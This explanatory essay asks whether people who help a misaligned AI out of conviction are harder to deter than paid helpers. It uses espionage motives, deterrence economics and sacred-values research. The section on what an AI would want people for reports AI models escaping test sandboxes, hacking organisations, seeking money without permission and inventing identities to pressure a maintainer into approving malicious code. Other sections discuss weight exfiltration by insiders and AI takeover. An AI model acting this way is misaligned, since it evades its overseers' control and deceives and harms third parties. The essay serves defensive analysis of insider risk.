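# Why people who help an AI out of conviction would be harder to deter than those who are paid

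## The people who might help an AI, and their motives

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Some people might knowingly help such an AI act against its developers, or against humanity at large. They might do it for money, under threat, or because they believe in the AI or in a cause it serves. The believers seem likely to be the hardest to deter, because the threat of prison matters less to someone who thinks the cause is worth going to prison for, and there is no obvious sum that would buy them off. But this claim combines several separate questions, which may have different answers.

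An engineer at an AI company might have access through their job to a model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model where the company can't monitor it or shut it down. The engineer might copy the file to an outside server because someone has promised them half a million dollars. They might also do it without any promise of money, because after months of working with the model they have come to think it deserves freedom. The act and the damage are the same either way, but the motive may affect whether the company or the law could have changed the engineer's mind beforehand.

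### What an AI would still want people for

AI models no longer need a human accomplice to break into computers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, models undergoing cybersecurity tests got around the controls that kept them off the internet. They then compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. They were trying to get the answers to a test. OpenAI called these dangerous actions "that no human directed". Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* recounts that Anthropic then looked for similar cases. It found that several of its Claude models had reached the internet from supposedly sealed environments and hacked into three organisations, as early as April. One of the models had tried to access money without permission.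 Center for AI Safety's next newsletter reported that Meta later found its models had done similar things.

These episodes lower the value of a human helper, though not to zero. The OpenAI models ran with reduced safeguards and had a narrow goal. Getting out of a test environment is also much easier than staying in operation once the owner has noticed. OpenAI's response included quarantining the weights of the model mainly responsible. Such a quarantine doesn't affect a copy on somebody else's server, which is what the engineer in the example provides.

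Someone has to own or rent the server an AI runs on, and the law makes it hard for an AI to do either itself. According to *The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for blockchain infrastructure for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), an agent cannot use ordinary financial services or make binding agreements without a legal entity to sponsor it, and even a shell company leaves it dependent on human directors or beneficiaries. US law does not recognise AI systems as legal persons, and Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have banned AI personhood, according to AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). Cryptocurrency would let an AI make some payments without a bank, but the AI would still need a person or company to sign a lease. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an early essay on how AI systems might overpower humanity, describes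 human allies who would rent servers and acquire property for an "AI headquarters", which the authorities would struggle to detect because on paper it belonged to a person.

Krook (2026) argues in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that an agent able to hire people online gains the physical abilities of a human, such as driving, carrying things and meeting other people. A marketplace called RentAHuman already exists for this purpose. The news outlet Semafor mentions an agent that was helping to run a convention, noticed that the beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected the 303 job offers publicly visible on the site one day in February. Of these, 99 had come through software connections rather than the ordinary web page, though a human may have been behind some of them. Median pay was $25 per worker.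 Jobs that involved posing as someone else or lending one's own identity paid more, at a median of $60 an hour.

Errands are therefore cheap, but an AI could not easily buy an insider's help on such a site. An insider is a person with authorised access to an organisation's systems, premises or secrets, such as the engineer or the technician who can walk into a data centre. Insiders are scarce, and employers vet and watch them, so what would deter them matters more than what would deter a courier.

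### Kinds of helper

A *committed helper* knowingly assists an AI because they believe in it or in a cause it serves. A *paid helper* does so for money or another personal reward, and a *coerced helper* does so because of threats or blackmail. An *unwitting helper* does not know what they are assisting.

Many of the people an AI might use, including many it pays, would be unwitting. Workers on RentAHuman see a task's description but not its purpose. They also cannot tell who is hiring them. Mehta and Deshkumar found that 300 of the 303 offers were labelled "human", including every one that had arrived through a software connection. An agent may also try to get help without offering anything. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity exercise run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. According to AISI's *Incident Report*,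 the agent invented several online identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. AISI stresses that the agent did not escape, because the testers had deliberately left internet access on, and that it cannot yet say how far the agent believed the exercise was fictional. If the maintainer had approved the code, though, they would have helped the agent while thinking they were doing routine work.

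Krook argues that a hired worker's criminal liability probably depends on what they knew, under a principle that protects "innocent agents" whom someone else has used to commit a crime. The threat of punishment does little to deter a person who sees nothing criminal in what they are doing. Warnings and better checks may help, but the claim that people who act out of conviction are harder to deter than those who are paid is about people who know what they are helping.

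### Motives, and why they mix

Intelligence services have a much older list of reasons why people betray a trust, known as MICE: money, ideology, compromise (or coercion) and ego. Charney and Irvin (2016), in *The Psychology of Espionage*, trace it to a 1988 memoir by Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who had defected to the United States. *Money* covers greed, but also needs such as a relative's medical bills. *Ideology* covers people such as the Cambridge Five, the British communists who spied for the Soviet Union, and Ana Montes, an American defence analyst who spied for Cuba. *Compromise* means blackmail, for instance after a planned seduction. Levchenko used *ego* to mean the wish for challenge and excitement.

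Paid, committed and coerced helpers correspond roughly to money, ideology and coercion, but ego has no clear match. In 1992, US defence researchers reviewed 120 espionage cases and, in place of ego, listed disgruntlement or revenge, the wish to please another person, and thrills or self-importance. An engineer who leaks an AI's weights to get back at a manager is neither a believer nor, in the usual sense, a mercenary. Revenge could be counted as a personal reward, which would make the engineer "paid", but that label might mislead a company into trying to buy back the loyalty of someone it had humiliated. People who help an AI to please it are just as hard to classify, because someone who has grown fond of a chatbot could be committed or could be seeking the reward of its approval. The definition of a committed helper includes belief in the AI itself, so affection can count, but only when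 it comes with some such belief.

Charney and Irvin consider MICE a poor tool for prediction. It began as conventional wisdom, without research behind it, and its categories are so broad that an investigator can easily make a case fit one. People also give more than one reason for spying. Michael Walker, a US Navy seaman who joined his father's Soviet spy ring, testified that he had done it "for the money and to please my father". The desire for money may involve other motives, because being paid may make a person feel valued. Ideology may be a spy's motive, or it may be a way to justify having taken the money. Project Slammer, a government study based on interviews with 30 imprisoned American spies, suggests that such justifications are common. The spies did not regard themselves as traitors, and they tended to see themselves as special and not as bad people, and to describe espionage as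 their only option.

The engineer may also have mixed motives. They may believe that the model deserves freedom and also accept half a million dollars, or they may have come to that belief at about the time they were offered the money. An AI that recruits people could also appeal to more than one motive. The Cold Takes essay lists deception, blackmail and sincere promises of better treatment later as methods that AI systems could combine. If the report of a case gives a single motive, it is worth asking who assigned it and on what evidence.

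### What commitment is not

Someone who helps an AI out of conviction need not be a fanatic. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on the ideologies behind the worst atrocities since 1800, lists three marks of fanaticism: absolute certainty about facts and morals, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a readiness to use any means, including brutal violence. It distinguishes fanaticism from strong moral conviction, citing Martin Luther King Jr., whose views were radical for his time but who remained open to evidence and opposed violence. The engineer could likewise have doubts, hate nobody, and refuse to do anything that might get a person killed. Fanatical movements also contain conformists and cynical opportunists, so membership is weak evidence of commitment, which matters when using studies of militants to learn about believers.

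Sympathy with AI is far weaker than commitment, which here means acting to help an AI against its developers. The AI Frontiers article publicly urges legislators to keep open the possibility of legal status for AI, and it takes seriously the view that some future systems might be conscious. It also says that today's language models probably should not receive personhood. Even people already devoted to AI systems, whose sympathy goes much further, may never help one against its developers.

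Delusion is harder to separate from conviction, because the two can look alike from outside. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail, a young man with a mental illness, told a companion chatbot called Sarai that he was an assassin and meant to kill the Queen. The chatbot replied "I'm impressed", and later told him that he could do it. Police arrested him carrying a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence. Krook reports that the judge found the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime. But Chail was not helping an AI, since the plan was his own and the chatbot had no aim that his crime would have served. Mental illness may well make a person unresponsive to threats, but it does so for different reasons than conviction does, and it calls for treatment more than deterrence. A belief is also not delusional just because most people reject it. Scientists disagree about whether AI systems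 could be conscious, so an engineer who thinks a model is owed something may be wrong without being ill.

### Deterring people and disabling them

Deterring someone means influencing a choice they are still free to make. *Deterrence by punishment* is threatening a penalty afterwards, such as dismissal, a lawsuit or prison. *Deterrence by denial* is making the act unlikely to succeed. For example, if two people must approve every transfer of the AI's weights, and the network cuts off any large upload, an engineer may conclude there is no point in trying.

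*Incapacitation* means removing a person's ability to act, and it works whatever the person wants. For example, the company revokes the engineer's access, or a court sends them to prison. A measure can work in more than one of these ways. A prison sentence incapacitates the engineer for some years and is also a threat to everybody who reads about it. An upload limit deters by denial if the engineer knows of it and gives up the idea. If the engineer tries anyway and the transfer fails, the limit has prevented the theft without deterring anyone. This difference affects how much the claim matters, because committed helpers could be very hard to deter without being hard to stop.

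### The claim in four parts

Spelled out, the claim is that committed helpers, compared with paid ones:

1. resist threats, so that the prospect of punishment changes their behaviour less;
2. refuse offers, so that money or other rewards will not buy them off or turn them into informers;
3. leave fewer traces, so that investigators have less to find;
4. serve more reliably, so that the AI gets more out of them and risks less.

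Only resistance to threats and offers bears directly on deterrence. Traces matter indirectly, because people have less to fear from a penalty if they are unlikely to be caught. Reliability affects how useful a helper is to the AI, and therefore how much harm follows if deterrence fails.

A helper could easily fit some parts of the claim and not others. Someone who is ready to go to prison for a model's freedom may also want the world to know why, and so tell friends or post a manifesto beforehand. That person's bank account would show no payment, but the post would be visible. Someone who can't be bribed might still argue with their handler (the person or system that directs them and receives what they deliver), or quit when the AI stops acting in line with the cause. A paid helper may be discreet and punctual because the next payment depends on it. A coerced helper, whom the comparison leaves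 out, would probably serve the AI worst. Charney and Irvin call coercion the least reliable method of recruitment, because a coerced spy mainly wants to escape punishment, cooperates only as far as necessary and may break free at the first chance.

The claim also becomes true by definition if an observer decides that a helper was committed because threats did not stop them. A fair test has to establish the motive from other evidence, such as what the person said and did before anyone threatened them, or whether they turned down money that they could safely have taken.

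## The arithmetic of deterrence for paid and committed helpers

Economists treat crime as a choice like any other, which gives a rough way to estimate how large a threat it would take to stop someone. In the essay *Crime and Punishment* (1974), first published in 1968, Gary Becker assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to get more from it than from anything else they could do with the same time and resources. On this view, criminals have the same basic motives as everyone else but differ in what they stand to gain and lose.

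In the simplest form of the model, a person acts when the expected benefit is greater than p × S, where p is the chance of punishment as they see it and S is what the punishment would cost them in money. For a prison sentence, Becker adds the earnings a prisoner would lose to the value they place on their freedom and comforts. If the engineer who might copy an AI's weights to an outside server would lose five years' pay at $300,000 a year, and would pay another $500,000 to avoid prison itself, their S is $2 million. The same sentence costs more for people who could earn more outside prison, so a well-paid insider has more to lose than a courier.

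Becker describes an offender's income from crime as "monetary plus psychic", which leaves room for a cause. To compare paid and committed helpers, it helps to write the benefit as G + sC. G is personal gain, C is what the success of the cause is worth to the helper, and s is the chance that the act succeeds. The helper acts when

G + sC > pS

C is the largest sacrifice the helper would make to secure success, not the price at which they would sell out. Someone with a C of $4 million would accept a sure loss of up to that amount if it guaranteed the result.

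### A worked example

Suppose the penalty, S, is $2 million for everyone. A paid helper who gets $200,000 and cares nothing for the cause is indifferent between taking and refusing the job when the chance of punishment is 10%, because 10% of $2 million is $200,000. At 15%, the expected penalty is $300,000, and the job is no longer worth taking.

A believer takes no money, has a C of $4 million and thinks the act has an even chance of success. The expected benefit is therefore $2 million, and with a 15% chance of punishment, the expected penalty is far smaller. To deter the believer at that rate, the penalty would have to be worth more than about $13 million. Better detection alone would not be enough, because even if punishment were certain, the expected penalty would only equal the expected benefit.

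Lowering the chance of success has a much larger effect. If the company's controls cut s from 0.5 to 0.05, the believer's expected benefit falls to $200,000, and a 15% chance of punishment is enough to deter them. The same controls make no difference to a paid helper who gets the money in advance, though one who gets it only on delivery has to worry about failure.

| Helper | Expected benefit | Chance of punishment that would deter, if S is $2 million | Penalty that would deter, if p is 15% |
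|---|---|---|---|
| Paid $200,000 in advance | $200,000 | above 10% | above $1.3 million |
| Paid $200,000 on delivery, s = 0.5 | $100,000 | above 5% | above $0.7 million |
| Believer, C = $4 million, s = 0.5 | $2 million | none | above $13.3 million |
| Believer, C = $4 million, s = 0.05 | $200,000 | above 10% | above $1.3 million |
| Believer, s = 0.05, also paid $200,000 in advance | $400,000 | above 20% | above $2.7 million |

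The numbers are invented, and other numbers would reverse the comparison. A mild sympathiser with a C of $300,000 and an even chance of success expects a benefit of $150,000, so they are easier to deter than the $200,000 mercenary. A mercenary with $3 million already in the bank would go ahead even if punishment were certain. The formula supports the claim that believers are harder to deter only when sC is larger than the paid helper's fee.

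Lowering s also has limits. With a 15% chance of punishment, the believer in the example gives up once s falls below 7.5%. If C were $40 million, s would have to fall below 0.75%, which would be hard for any security system to achieve. Trager and Zagorcheva (2005) make the same point about terrorists in *Deterring Terrorism*: if motivation is high enough, a small chance of success will outweigh a high chance of punishment. They define motivation as how much terrorists value their political goals over other things, such as life, liberty and property. In the formula, that is roughly the size of C compared with S.

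Trager and Zagorcheva suggest threatening people early, while success is still doubtful. When the engineer is only asking around about servers, the chance of success, s, might be 0.1, and the expected benefit is $400,000. When the copy is nearly finished, s might be 0.9 and the benefit $3.6 million. At a 15% chance of punishment, deterring the engineer takes a penalty of about $2.7 million at the start and $24 million at the end. Early steps are harder to detect, as Trager and Zagorcheva acknowledge, but a smaller chance of detection can also be enough to deter someone at that stage.

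### Certainty and severity

Research on actual offenders finds that it matters whether a government doubles p or doubles S, although the two are equivalent in the formula. Tyler (2025), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, ranks the likelihood of punishment as the strongest influence on behaviour, followed by its speed and then its severity. The criminologist Daniel Nagin argues more specifically in *Deterrence* that it is the certainty of being caught that deters people. There is much less evidence about the later steps of prosecution, conviction and sentencing.

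Nagin relies partly on five studies of the threat of prison. In a randomised trial, Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski found that the imminent threat of even a short jail stay strongly motivated people to pay overdue court fines. The threat of longer sentences had less effect. Helland and Tabarrok found that arrest rates were about 20% lower among Californians who faced 25 years or more for a third serious offence than among similar people who did not. Lee and McCrary found almost no drop in offending among young people in Florida when they turned 18 and became liable to adult penalties. Nagin concludes that adding years to an already long sentence deters few people, if any.

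Becker's explanation is that offenders like risk. A 10% chance of losing $2 million and a 20% chance of losing $1 million cost the same on average, but people who dislike risk would fear the first more. If offenders fear the second more, they must on balance like risk. Nagin points instead to the consequences of arrest that don't depend on the sentence, such as disapproval from friends and family and the loss of social standing.

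Those costs may be much lower for a believer. An engineer whose friends share the cause might gain standing by being arrested. None of the five studies was about people acting for a cause, so the finding about certainty may not apply to committed helpers.

Some deterrence probably works even on helpers who do not fear arrest, because measures that protect a target often lower the chance of success as well as raising the risk of arrest. Nagin thinks police deter mainly as "sentinels", whose visible presence puts people off before they start. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, street robbery rose sharply, while fraud, which depends less on visible policing, changed less. A guard beside a server likewise raises an engineer's risk of arrest and makes a theft less likely to succeed.

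### Three ways conviction changes the sum

The worked example treats conviction as a larger benefit. The obvious response is to lower s, but a company or government could also offer the believer a better alternative. Becker's offender compares a crime with the alternatives, and Trager and Zagorcheva argue that every deterrent threat includes an offer about what will happen if the other side holds back. Suppose the engineer thinks that a lawful campaign has a 20% chance of winning the AI its freedom, and that a theft would ruin the campaign. The theft would then raise the chance of freedom from 20% to 50%, a gain worth $1.2 million to the engineer instead of $2 million. That still outweighs an expected penalty of $300,000. If better security also cut the theft's chance of success to 25%, the gain would be only $200,000, less than the expected penalty, and the engineer would do better to campaign.

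Conviction can also make a penalty feel smaller. To someone who sees prison as martyrdom, part of the sentence is an honour. A harsher sentence may bring more honour along with more suffering, so raising S might barely change the felt penalty. A quiet dismissal or a modest penalty could deter such a person better than a famous trial.

The felt penalty also shrinks if the helper expects the AI to win and cancel the punishment. If the helper sees an 80% chance that the AI will win and free them almost at once, a penalty of $2 million feels like $400,000. This applies to paid helpers as well as believers. The mercenary paid $200,000 in advance, who would otherwise go ahead only if the chance of punishment were below 10%, would now go ahead at any chance below 50%.

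Deterrence depends partly on whether the helper thinks the AI needs them to win. If victory depends on the theft, the helper faces punishment only if the theft fails. With an even chance of success and a 15% chance of punishment after a failure, the expected penalty is $150,000 instead of $300,000. Better security would then deter the helper in two ways, by making success less likely and by making the punishment more likely to last. But a helper who is sure the AI will win anyway has little principled reason to steal, because the theft adds almost nothing to the cause. They might still help to be on the winning side, either because they hope for a reward, which belongs under G, or because they fear what the winner will do to people who refused, which makes them partly a coerced helper.

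People who expect a rescue have an unusual reason to care about how quickly punishment comes. Nagin notes that the effect of speed is ambiguous in theory, since a person may prefer to get a prison term over with. But an engineer who expects the AI to win within three years would hardly be threatened by a trial in four years, whereas a later victory could not fully undo the loss of their job and liberty next week. Evidence that the AI is unlikely to win, or would not free anyone if it did, would also restore some of the penalty's deterrent effect.

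The formula is hardest to apply to helpers who refuse to weigh costs at all. Experiments have found that some people treat certain values as non-negotiable, and a helper of this kind would not ask whether $2 million was too much to lose. Raising p or S would not deter them, and neither would offering money. The remaining options are to persuade them that the act is wrong by their own values, or to take away their ability to do it.

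Even so, people who refuse to weigh the consequences for themselves may still care whether a plan will work. Trager and Zagorcheva suggest that people who would give their lives if success were certain may be unwilling to start something that might not advance their cause. The engineer may be indifferent to prison but still care about wasting the only chance to free the AI, or about discrediting others who want the same thing. Either outcome would harm the cause itself, so a person can weigh it without betraying the cause. These concerns give a company some influence over a believer who would ignore every threat to their own comfort.

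### When the act is its own reward

The believers discussed so far want a result. Other people want to do the act for its own sake, and criminologists have long suspected that punishment deters them less. William Chambliss argued in 1967 that the law punishes most severely the people and crimes it is least able to deter. He distinguished *instrumental* offences, which are a means to an end, as most thefts are, from *expressive* ones, which are an end in themselves, as crimes of passion often are. He also distinguished people with a high commitment to crime as a way of life from people with a low one. According to Thomas and Williams in *Deterrence of Crime*, he concluded that punishment was most likely to deter instrumental offences, whether the offender's commitment was high or low.

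Commitment to crime as a way of life fits a professional burglar better than a believer. An engineer who steals an AI's weights once, to free it, has a clear purpose but little commitment in this sense, so under the scheme the theft would count as an offence that punishment deters. Thomas and Williams thought this definition too narrow and proposed measuring commitment by a person's emotional tie to the act, its priority over the alternatives and its place in the person's self-image. By that standard the engineer could be highly committed. They expected highly committed people to be harder to deter even when the act was instrumental, and hardest to deter when it was expressive.

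Their own test of this was limited. They asked 100 students and some colleagues to judge how expressive six serious crimes were, from homicide to burglary. They then compared this ranking with four earlier studies of how closely the rate of each crime followed the chance of imprisonment. In three of the studies, the more expressive crimes responded less, with correlations between −0.64 and −0.76, while the fourth showed almost no relationship. With only six crimes, correlations of that size could easily be due to chance. Thomas and Williams also had no data on commitment.

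Adding a term, E, to the benefit lets the formula include a believer who values the act itself. E is what having tried is worth to them. Suppose the engineer thinks that anyone who works on the AI and does nothing shares the guilt for its captivity, and that trying to free it is worth $1 million to them even if the attempt fails. Perfect security would reduce sC to zero but wouldn't change the $1 million. At a 15% chance of punishment, the engineer would still act. To deter them, the company would have to raise the chance above 50% or the penalty above $6.7 million.

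E works like money paid in advance, because the helper has it whether or not the plan succeeds. The engineer who only wants to have tried therefore resembles the prepaid mercenary more than the believer who wants a result, and a large enough threat might still deter them. The engineer is also less dangerous if the security holds, since a failed attempt does not free the AI. A lawful act, such as resigning in public, might satisfy the same need, unless the engineer feels that anything short of breaking the law is cowardice.

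### Whether the formula can be wrong

One objection is that the formula fits every outcome and so doesn't explain any of them. C has no market price, so an economist can say it must have been high if the engineer steals the weights and low if they don't.

The engineer's earlier choices can give a rough figure for C, though the objection holds for any C inferred from the crime itself. If the engineer once gave up $300,000 in pay to campaign for AI rights, and thought the campaign had a 10% chance of success, then success was worth at least $3 million to them, provided they had no other reason to give up the pay. An investigator could calculate that figure before any theft and use it to predict what the engineer would do next.

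The formula also has testable implications that do not depend on the exact value of C. If a prepaid mercenary and a believer expect the same benefit, a higher chance of punishment should affect them in the same way. A lower chance of success should affect only the believer, unless the believer values the act itself.

Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, came close to making this comparison. They gathered records of 1,101 attempted hijackings between 1931 and 2003, with fuller details for 828, and estimated how new policies changed the time until the next attempt. They used terrorism databases to identify terrorist hijackings, so the classification did not depend on how anyone had responded to the policies. Attempts became less frequent after early 1973, when US airports installed metal detectors and the government required police at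 passenger checkpoints. Attempts to divert aircraft to Cuba became rarer after Cuba made hijacking a crime in 1970. But the policies significantly reduced only non-terrorist hijackings.

This supports the idea that people who act for a cause are harder to deter. It fits less well with the idea that lowering their chance of success will stop them, because metal detectors lower that chance. The terrorists may have had a different idea of success. In the data, a hijacking was a success only if the hijackers took control, reached their destination and avoided immediate arrest or death, so the attacks of 11 September 2001 would count as failures. In 1980, three men seized an Air France airliner over Beirut to draw attention to the disappearance of a religious leader in Libya. They would still have drawn that attention if they had been arrested on landing.

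The result may also reflect where the hijackings took place. Airports outside the United States adopted metal detectors only gradually, so some terrorists may have faced little change. Dugan and colleagues had no data on foreign security policies. Three of the main policies also took effect within about a month, so their effects are hard to tell apart.

According to the formula, offering the engineer money to leave the weights alone should make the theft less attractive or, at worst, make no difference. If the offer made a wavering engineer more determined to steal them, that would contradict the formula whatever the value of C.

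## Experiments on offers made against deeply held values

Offering people money to give something up can make them more determined to keep it. When researchers added a payment to hypothetical peace deals, some Israelis and Palestinians became angrier about the deals and more supportive of violence to oppose them. This *backfire effect* appeared among people who held the issue as a *sacred value*, meaning they refused to trade it for material goods. If people who believe in an AI's cause react the same way, a company that offers them money to stop could do worse than one that offers nothing.

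### Trades that people refuse to consider

*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines sacred values as those that a community treats as infinitely important and so refuses to compare with ordinary goods. They need not be religious, and the paper's examples include racial equality and, for radical libertarians, personal autonomy. A *taboo trade-off* puts such a value on the same scale as money, as when someone offers to buy a baby or a vote. A *tragic trade-off* is a choice between two sacred values, as when a hospital must decide which of two dying patients gets its only donor liver. Few people would think worse of the hospital's staff for weighing the options.

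Tetlock and colleagues argue that a taboo trade-off offends because the comparison itself damages the value. Someone who works out what a friendship is worth in dollars is no longer much of a friend, even if they never accept money for it. On this theory, people feel outrage at anyone who considers such a trade, and the outrage grows the longer that person takes to refuse. People who have considered one themselves feel tainted and try to reaffirm their loyalty, a response the researchers call *moral cleansing*. In two experiments, participants reacted in both ways to proposals that put a price on sacred values.

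The theory suggests how a company's offer of money might backfire if an engineer is thinking of copying an AI's weights to free it. Before the offer, leaving the weights alone would only have been cautious. Once the company has offered the engineer $300,000 to leave them alone, doing so means selling the AI's freedom. An engineer who was tempted by the money may also want to prove their loyalty to the AI.

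Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that people may not live up to such values. Some researchers call the values "pseudo-sacred", because participants in laboratory experiments often gave way fairly easily. But Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) point out in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* that most of those participants were North American students answering unrealistic questions. In their own study, they put more realistic trades to people living in the conflict they were studying.

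### Peace deals with and without money

Ginges and colleagues surveyed 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Half of the students identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, two militant Islamist groups. Among the settlers, 46% said it was never permissible to give up part of the "Land of Israel", however great the benefit. About 54% of the students treated both Jerusalem and the refugees' right to return to their former homes as sacred, and more than 80% of the refugees treated the right of return as sacred. The researchers called these people moral absolutists. The other participants also opposed compromise but had not ruled it out entirely.

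Every deal involved a Jewish state and a Palestinian state side by side. In each experiment, a random third of the participants reacted to a compromise alone, another third to the same compromise with an added benefit, and the rest to the same compromise with a symbolic concession by the other side.

| Participants | Compromise by their side | Added benefit | Symbolic concession by the other side |
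|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Recognise the Jewish people's sacred and historic right to Israel | Israel pays Palestine $1 billion a year for 10 years | Israel recognises the Palestinians' right to a state and apologises for the wrongs done to them |
| Students | Give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
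| Settlers | Give up 99% of the West Bank | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
| Settlers | Recognise the right of return as historically legitimate, without taking in refugees | Peace and prosperity, free of war and terrorism | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's historic right to the land |
| Refugees | Give up the right of return | The United States and the European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
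| Refugees | Recognise the Jewish people's right to Israel and settle only in Palestine | Peace and prosperity, free of Israeli violence | Israel symbolically recognises the right of return as legitimate |

The researchers measured anger or disgust at the deal and support for violent opposition to it. Settlers and refugees predicted how much their own side would support violence, rather than stating their own support. Refugees also said whether they would feel joy at hearing of a suicide attack.

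In all three populations, the added benefit reduced anger and support for violence among people who had not ruled out compromise, as an economist would expect, but increased both among the absolutists. Ginges and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which detect only differences in the predicted direction and so reach statistical significance more easily. But the p-values for settlers and students were below 0.01, so those results would also be significant in two-tailed tests.

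The symbolic concession made absolutists less hostile. It roughly halved the odds that a student would express intense anger and disgust, and the odds that a refugee would report joy at a suicide attack. Among settlers, it cut the odds of intense support for violence by about three quarters, though the evidence that it lowered their average support was weaker (one-tailed p ≈ 0.06).

All the participants already opposed compromise, so the added benefit made existing opponents more hostile but did not create new ones. An engineer who is still wavering may be more like the people who had not ruled out a trade, in which case an offer could work. In the formula for deterrence, an offer can at worst make no difference, which is wrong for the absolutists. An economist could repair the formula by including the shame of being bought, but the shame would have to outweigh the whole payment.

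The backfire effect appeared among settlers both when the money came from the United States, Israel's ally, and when the benefit was peace, so it did not depend on cash or on who was paying. However, the benefits went to a whole people or to every family. Nobody offered a participant a private payment to desert the cause. Such a payment might be more insulting or more tempting.

*Psychology out of the Laboratory* (2011), by Ginges, Atran and colleagues, reports evidence that comes closer to a personal offer. Atran asked Farhin, an Indonesian militant who had helped to bomb the Philippine ambassador's residence, how he would respond if a rich relative gave a lot of money to the cause in return for his cancelling or postponing a suicide attack. Farhin said he would throw the money in the relative's face. The article also reports a 2005 survey in which Palestinians judged whether it was acceptable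 for the family of a "martyr" to ask for compensation. The researchers varied the sum from 10,000 to 1 million Jordanian dinars, and larger requests seemed less acceptable to respondents. This suggests that raising an offer could make it more offensive, but the respondents were judging somebody else's request.

The most realistic case is in Atran's *What Sustains Wars* (2025), a review of research on why people keep fighting. Shortly before Israel removed its settlers from Gaza, Atran's team presented them with the compensation package the government was then offering. The settlers fiercely rejected it, and it made them more ready to use violence against their own government.

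### Why an apology worked better than money

The symbolic concessions gave participants no material benefit. For example, when the Palestinians gave up their claim to return, the deal had already ruled out any return of refugees to Israel. The concessions also did not seem to make participants more confident that the deal would be carried out peacefully, so the concessions probably did not work just by making the other side look trustworthy.

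Ginges and colleagues expected the gestures to work because people can weigh one sacred value against another and want losses to be fair. If the other side also gives up something sacred, both sides lose something of the same kind, so the deal resembles a tragic trade-off rather than an exchange of a sacred value for cash. Recognition may also matter in itself, since an apology concedes that the people receiving it were wronged. Some deals involved a loss and others an acknowledgement, and the study does not establish which did more to reduce hostility.

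Interviews with leaders produced similar results. Atran recounts proposing such deals to Mousa Abu Marzouk, then deputy chairman of Hamas, who became angry at the idea of American aid and said, "We do not sell ourselves for any amount." But he called an Israeli apology for 1948, when Palestinians lost their homes, important "as a beginning", though not enough. Binyamin Netanyahu likewise wanted proof that Palestinian recognition of Israel was sincere, such as changes to textbooks. A gesture that looks like a negotiating trick may achieve little.

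Money also became more acceptable when paying it admitted a wrong. Hamas leaders included *diya*, a traditional payment to victims or their heirs, among the steps that could accompany an apology. In the experiments, by contrast, people were offered money to drop a claim. A company might likewise get further by acknowledging the engineer's concern for the AI than by paying them to ignore it, although the engineer would have to believe the acknowledgement was sincere.

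### Refusing money and accepting prison

People who turn down money are not necessarily willing to suffer for their cause. In *The Devoted Actor* (2016), Atran argues that people become willing to make extreme sacrifices for sacred values, particularly when those values are tied to a group. *Devoted actors* combine a sacred value with *identity fusion*, a feeling of being one with the group. To measure fusion, researchers show people pairs of circles, one for themselves and one for the group, and ask which pair best represents the relationship. Those who choose complete overlap count as fused.

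Sheikh, Gómez and Atran (2016) tested the combination in *Empirical Evidence for the Devoted Actor Model*. They interviewed 260 people in two Moroccan neighbourhoods that had been home to jihadist bombers. They treated sharia, or Islamic law, as sacred for participants who said delaying its full imposition was unacceptable "no matter how great the benefits". About 43% of participants were fused with a group of friends whom they considered brothers and sisters. Everyone then rated their willingness to lose their job or income, go to jail, use violence, let their children suffer physical punishment, or die for sharia.

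In one neighbourhood, Sidi Moumen in Casablanca, only fused people who also held sharia sacred were, on average, more willing than unwilling to make these sacrifices. Those who held it sacred without being fused would not accept a delay in exchange for any benefit, but on average they were not willing to accept jail or death. The engineer could likewise be impossible to bribe and still fear prison. In the other neighbourhood, Jemaa Mezuak in Tetouan, people agreed so strongly with the statements that Sheikh and colleagues could not properly test the combination of fusion and sacred values.

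Their second study was an online experiment with 644 Spaniards. The researchers counted democracy as sacred for the 23% who would refuse any sum of money to say publicly that they would give it up, and 46% of participants were fused with a close group of friends. Some participants were randomly assigned to write about how Islamic State and al-Qaeda interpret sharia, and the rest wrote about how they had learned of the study. Among those reminded of jihadism, people who were fused and held democracy sacred were the most willing to make sacrifices for it. Without the reminder, willingness was very low in every group. In a Spanish sample that Atran describes in the 2025 review, devoted actors were on average more unwilling than willing to make sacrifices, even under threat.

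In both countries, fusion and sacred values were uncorrelated. But only the reminder was assigned at random, so some third factor, such as a tendency to make strong statements, could lead the same people to choose overlapping circles, refuse every sum and say that they would die for a cause.

Interviews with combatants come closer to actual sacrifice. Between 2015 and 2018, Atran's team studied members of Islamic State and of forces fighting it in Iraq, including the PKK (a secular Marxist-Leninist Kurdish group), the Kurdish Peshmerga, a Sunni militia and the Iraqi army. The fighters most willing to die were fused with their comrades, held sacred values and thought spiritual strength mattered more than weapons and numbers. When the researchers asked about physical strength, some Islamic State and PKK fighters threw down the tablets they were using to answer and said that only spiritual strength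 counted. These two groups expressed the greatest willingness to make sacrifices, and their casualties and time at the front supported what they said.

Such records are better evidence than a questionnaire, although casualties also depend on where commanders send a unit. Long service under fire could also produce fusion, which would make devotion partly a result of fighting.

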